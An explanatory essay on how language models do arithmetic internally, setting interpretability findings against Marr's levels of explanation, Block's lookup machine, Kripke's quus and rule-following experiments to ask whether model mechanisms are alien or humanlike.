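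Even when a model's written steps are genuine, they leave part of the process unexplained. A model that writes "6 plus 9 is 15" still has to produce the 15 inside the network, just as a person adding on paper usually has to recall that sum.

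## How alien the mechanism is

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without a separate carrying step, yet describes one when a user asks how it got the answer. The missing step seems to suggest an alien mechanism, though the model also uses a memorized fact about 6 and 9 and a rough estimate of the total, which is less strange. Whether the mechanism is alien may depend on how closely one compares it with human arithmetic, since two systems can follow the same plan and still differ in every detail.

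### Answers and explanations without the procedure

Models learn from human text, which contains answers and explanations but not a record of what happens in a person's brain during a sum. This fits Anthropic's suggestion that Claude learned to explain arithmetic separately from learning to do it.

Humanlike output is weak evidence of humanlike thought. An observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under that hypothesis. Training pushes a model to answer 36 + 59 with "95" and to explain that it carried the 1, whatever process it uses internally, so an alien process is about as likely to produce these words as a humanlike one.

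Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give a reason to expect an alien process. Language models can memorise an enormous amount, and little in their design or training limits how many mechanisms they develop for one task, so they run many at once, some good and some poor. Beckmann and Queloz compare the output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members mostly work alone. People use shortcuts and parallel processes too, but they can override a shortcut and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases.

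Models also have an unusual pattern of abilities. Bie and colleagues point out that people learn arithmetic before advanced mathematics, while AI systems that win medals in mathematics competitions still get long sums wrong. The models they tested sometimes did better on longer sums than on shorter ones.

None of this proves that the mechanism is alien. The argument from training shows only that we can't tell from a model's output whether it is. Training on written explanations may also influence the mechanism indirectly. To predict the word after "6 plus 9 is", a model has to be able to add single digits, and it may use the same ability when it answers without writing out the steps.

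### Shortcuts that come with decimal numerals

Much of what researchers have found inside models would make sense to a schoolchild. The models store facts about pairs of digits, estimate totals and keep track of whether a number is even. The circles they use to represent numbers have periods such as 2, 5 and 10 because people write numbers in base 10. Fu and colleagues' models developed different periods in base 15.

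In a footnote, Beckmann and Queloz compare Claude's features for last digits to carrying, since people also work in steps of 10, 100 and 1,000. The resemblance is only partial, because the last digit leaves out the carry. When a column adds up to 15, a child writes down the 5, which is the remainder after dividing by 10, and carries the 1.

Goodfire concedes that storing a number on several circles probably seems alien, but points out that mathematicians commonly use the same technique, called Fourier decomposition. That makes the representation easier to explain but not humanlike, because mathematicians who know the technique don't add that way in their heads.

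Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August through the sum 8+6. Anyone who writes August as 8 in dates could do the same and subtract 12 at the end, so Goodfire underestimates people when it suspects that nobody uses this method. The plan is familiar, but the model carries it out with circles, which are unfamiliar.

The shortcuts that models share with people may be due more to decimal notation than to any similarity between their minds. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers being added, so any system trained on printed sums would benefit from learning this, however strange it was otherwise.

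### Which level is the question about?

The neuroscientist David Marr argued that researchers should explain an information-processing system at three levels: what it computes, what procedure it uses, and what hardware it runs on. He used addition as an example in *Vision* (1982). A child who adds from right to left and carries may follow the same procedure as a cash register, but with a brain instead of electronics.

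| Level | Child with pencil and paper | Claude answering at once |
|---|---|---|
| What it computes | The sum | The sum, at least up to 99+99 |
| Procedure | Columns from right to left, with a carry | A rough total and a last digit, in parallel |
| Hardware | Brain, pencil and paper | Computer chips |

The child and Claude compute the same thing on different hardware, so any real disagreement about how alien the mechanism is concerns the procedure. How alien the procedure seems depends on how finely it is described. A network might add by judging the size of the total, finding its last digit and choosing the number that fits both, which a person could also do. Described in finer detail, the same network might be combining positions on several circles, which no person is known to do.

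The essay *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* (Sodium, 2024) takes a similar view of explanation in general. It accepts several explanations of one forward pass, as long as each is faithful, complete, minimal and understandable.

The question still has an answer at a given level of description. For example, the child's procedure has a separate step for the carry, and Claude's apparently does not. This difference matters because carrying from column to column works for numbers of any length, while combining a rough estimate with one exact digit does not.

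The table also relies on the assumptions that the procedure matters even when the answers are the same, and that Claude computes the sum and not some other function that happens to agree with it. Ned Block devised a well-known argument about the first assumption, and Saul Kripke devised one about the second.

### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) argued against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

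Block imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in that time, so a very large team could in principle list every conversation in which one side's replies make sense. When a user types sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the user replies with C, the machine finds the ones that begin with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

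The machine always responds sensibly, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the team did all the thinking in advance. So whether behaviour is intelligent must depend partly on how it is produced.

Nobody could build this machine. Block's rough figures of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences and 100 sentences an hour give 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his argument concerns what the word "intelligence" means. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If he is right, the example gives no reason to judge intelligence by internal process.

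Even if Block is right, showing that a model adds in an alien way doesn't show that it lacks intelligence. In the same paper, Block imagines Martians who trade with people, contribute to their journals and turn out to have very different psychological mechanisms. He says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. The lookup machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which Block admits he can't define.

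### Between a table and a rule

A table of the answers to every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 would have 10,000 entries. A language model could store that many, so Claude's perfect score on these sums doesn't rule out such a table. For numbers of up to ten digits, the table would need 10²⁰ entries, which is more than ten billion for every weight in an 8-billion-weight model. A model that could reliably add numbers that long would need another method.

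The evidence from inside Claude points to a much smaller table than one of complete answers, in which each entry would serve only one sum. There are only 100 ordered pairs of last digits, and each pair occurs in many sums. For example, the feature for "6 plus 9" fits 200 of the 10,000 sums. In the schoolbook algorithm, the fact that 6+9 is 15 applies in any column with those digits, however long the numbers are.

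A mechanism with reusable parts lies between a complete lookup table and the schoolbook algorithm. It is closer to the algorithm when each part serves more cases, and when longer numbers don't require many more parts. The table grows a hundredfold with each extra digit, while the algorithm stays the same size. Counting the neurons a model needs for sums of different lengths would help show where its mechanism falls. Llama's 28 addition neurons are also reusable across tasks, since they work on months, weekdays and hours as well as plain sums.

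Nikankin and colleagues' "bag of heuristics" sounds like Block's "bag of tricks", but the comparison is misleading because the heuristics have to track the sum. Block considered adding the tricks, which came from a program by Joseph Weizenbaum, to a version of his machine that stores fewer conversations. Weizenbaum's program imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If a user mentioned their father, it could output a question about what else came to mind when they thought of him. That question sounds sensible whatever the father is like, while a neuron that promotes answers ending in 5 helps only if the answer does end in 5.

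### Kripke's quus

Suppose that someone has never added a number as large as 57, and now works out that 68+57 is 125. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke imagined a sceptic who says that the answer should have been 5. Perhaps, the sceptic suggests, this person has always used "plus" to mean a different function, called quus:

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

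Every sum the person has ever done fits both functions. The sceptic grants that the person knows their own mind and past behaviour perfectly, then asks what fact makes it true that they meant plus. Remembering an instruction such as "count the two groups together" doesn't help, because they might have meant something non-standard by "count" too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) surveys the replies. An obvious one, that the person was disposed to answer 125, has two problems. First, dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for anyone to take in, and another version of quus could differ from plus only for those numbers. Second, people make mistakes. If their dispositions determine the rule, someone who regularly forgets to carry is correctly computing some other function.

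Simon Blackburn replies that dispositions can extend to cases that never arise. A glass is fragile even on a planet it will never reach, and a person may likewise be disposed to add numbers they will never meet. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass could break there without becoming a different kind of thing, while the person would need an impossibly large brain to add some of those numbers. With such a brain they might also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would say they have that ability now.

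David Lewis proposed that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while following quus means doing something different. On his view, a person means plus because nothing in them amounts to an intention to do something different. This argument relies on the idea that some properties are more natural than others, and Boghossian doubts that the idea extends to mathematical functions.

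### A real counterpart to quus

The circles that researchers found in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B all have periods that divide 100, so 68+57 lands on the same points as 25. By themselves, these circles compute addition modulo 100, which agrees with ordinary addition only for totals below 100. This is something like Kripke's "quus", an invented function that matches addition for small numbers but not for large ones. The whole model can produce larger totals, so another part of it must supply the hundreds.

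Researchers can read every weight in a public model, which comes close to the complete knowledge that Kripke's sceptic allows, so they can investigate whether the model goes on in the same way, as Lewis requires. A network that computed quus would need a mechanism that detects numbers of 57 or more and replaces their sum with 5. If researchers found no such mechanism, Lewis's argument would support the view that the network adds. The sceptic could still object that any physical system can malfunction, and that the weights alone don't determine which outputs are malfunctions.

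In Kripke's own solution, as Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) summarise it in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, an answer counts as correct because it survives a community's practice of correcting mistakes. They argue that a model being tested faces only a fixed set of problems, whereas an ongoing practice holds a speaker to the rule. But people also treat 85 as a wrong answer to 36+59 when a model gives it. On Kripke's view, the same standard could therefore apply to a model whatever its mechanism, as it does to a pocket calculator.

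### Testing whether a model follows the rule

Barman and colleagues compare a model's training data to the finite set of sums in Kripke's argument. They conclude that correct answers, even on new problems, don't by themselves show that a model has learned the rule.

In one experiment, models received a written procedure for adding in columns. Each step adds the last digits of the two numbers and the carry, puts the resulting digit in front of the answer so far, and removes the last digit from each number. The models had to write down the state after every step, then the sum. With five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right, but its record of the steps was fully correct for only 24 of those 90.

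Most of the model's correct answers are therefore weak evidence that it followed the procedure. They don't prove that it used a different one, because a pupil can also calculate correctly but make mistakes when writing out the steps.

Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell to 39% on 35-digit numbers. Barman and colleagues argue that a system that had learned a rule should get worse only gradually on longer problems. But small errors accumulate as numbers get longer. If a model gets 90% of five-digit sums right and makes independent errors at a constant rate per digit, it should get 0.9⁷, or 48%, of 35-digit sums right, which is not far above Qwen3-32B's score. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 82% to 0%, while the same calculation predicts 25%. By this crude measure, Qwen3-32B could be following a rule with occasional slips, while Llama 3.1 70B breaks down on long numbers.

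A second experiment indicates that a model can state the right rule and still calculate wrongly. Qwen3-32B read word problems and wrote a general formula for each, such as (a − b − c) × d for the income from selling a day's leftover eggs. It then applied its formula to new numbers. Among the 191 problems for which its formula was correct, it got 181 answers right with ordinary numbers but only 90 with much larger or more awkward ones.

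People shouldn't face a lower standard than models. The blog post *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* (2025) points out that a nine-year-old who can multiply four-digit numbers passes the exam, and nobody tests the child on numbers with six and eight digits. It suggests that, for both people and models, inspecting the process may give better evidence of rule-following than exam scores. A child's written working can show that process, but a model's is just more output, so researchers have to look inside the network.

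### What the findings suggest about understanding

Beckmann and Queloz argue that models can understand some things, in the sense of grasping how facts connect. Their highest level, principled understanding, requires a model to replace memorised facts with a compact circuit that generates them. Their main example is Nanda and colleagues' network for addition modulo 113, which moved from memorising sums to using a general method. The dispute over whether such networks really multiply coordinates does little to weaken the argument, because any general method would support it.

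Large language models are messier. Beckmann and Queloz describe them as a "motley mix" of principled circuits, memorised answers and shallow shortcuts. This makes models hard to trust, because a correct answer doesn't show which mechanism produced it, and a bad circuit may override a good one. In research on logical arguments, for example, models contained a circuit that tracked logical form but were still less likely to accept a valid argument when it had absurd premises, such as "All apples are vegetations."

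Mitchell (2025) is more sceptical in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, which discusses a transformer trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes could read the state of the board from the transformer's internal values with 99.5% accuracy, which suggested that it had built a model of the game. Other researchers then found that it seemed to track the board with many small rules. For example, one rule updates three particular squares if a player has just moved to A4 and two neighbouring squares are occupied.

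Mitchell compares such collections of rules to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the movements of the planets fairly well but cumbersomely. The Othello rules fit one board size and wouldn't easily adapt to a larger one. Mitchell thinks models' arithmetic probably relies on similar collections. People probably use heuristics too, but Mitchell guesses that their limited memory, speed and energy force them to find more general principles.

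Changing the base would test how general a model's method of addition is. Someone who understands carrying can add 36 and 57 in base 8. Six and seven make thirteen, which is 15 in base 8, so they write 5 and carry 1. Three, five and one make nine, which is 11 in base 8, so the answer is 115. A model that relies on decimal circles and facts about decimal digits couldn't use them directly in base 8. If it answered base-8 sums at once and as accurately as decimal ones, that would be good evidence of a more general method.

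Beckmann and Queloz reply that such criticisms show only that models may be bad at discovering new principles during use. Models could still have learned other principles in training, much as people can apply a method they couldn't have invented. Sodium argues that a model of the world could itself consist of heuristics, but admits that almost anything can be broken down into heuristics if you allow enough of them. If so, finding heuristics in a network doesn't show that it lacks a general method, and calling everything a heuristic explains very little.

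### How far arithmetic is typical

Arithmetic is a narrow skill, and it is unusual in that schools teach an explicit procedure for it, which makes differences between people and models easy to see. Nobody learns to recognise a face by following written steps, so it is harder to say what a humanlike process for recognising faces would be.

Researchers have mostly studied small models that answer immediately, so their findings can't show how alien long written reasoning is.

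Parallel routes and rotation also appear outside arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" by two routes at once. The words "plays" and "sport" promote several sports, while the name promotes basketball. Claude 3.5 Haiku rotates its representation of the number of characters in a line of text to determine when to start a new one. Both examples are still small tasks that take a single forward pass.

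### Evidence that would help decide

Researchers could train two models on the same text, but remove every explanation of carrying from one copy. If both models developed the same internal method for immediate answers, that would support the view that models learn to explain arithmetic separately from learning to do it. If only the model trained on the explanations developed a separate carry, it must have learned some of the human procedure from them.

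The case that the mechanism is familiar would be stronger if people under time pressure made the same mistakes as models. One test would be to give people about a second to answer sums such as 36+59. Answers ten too high would suggest that people also combine an exact last digit with a poor estimate. Answers ten too low would be weaker evidence, because they might just reflect a forgotten carry.

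Comparing models with different internal codes for numbers would help show whether the code matters for explaining their behaviour. OLMo 2 32B adds accurately even though its number embeddings lack the clear wave pattern found in Llama's. If the two models made the same kinds of mistakes, the difference in code would matter little. If each model's code predicted mistakes that the other didn't make, describing only what the models compute would leave out something important about how they add.
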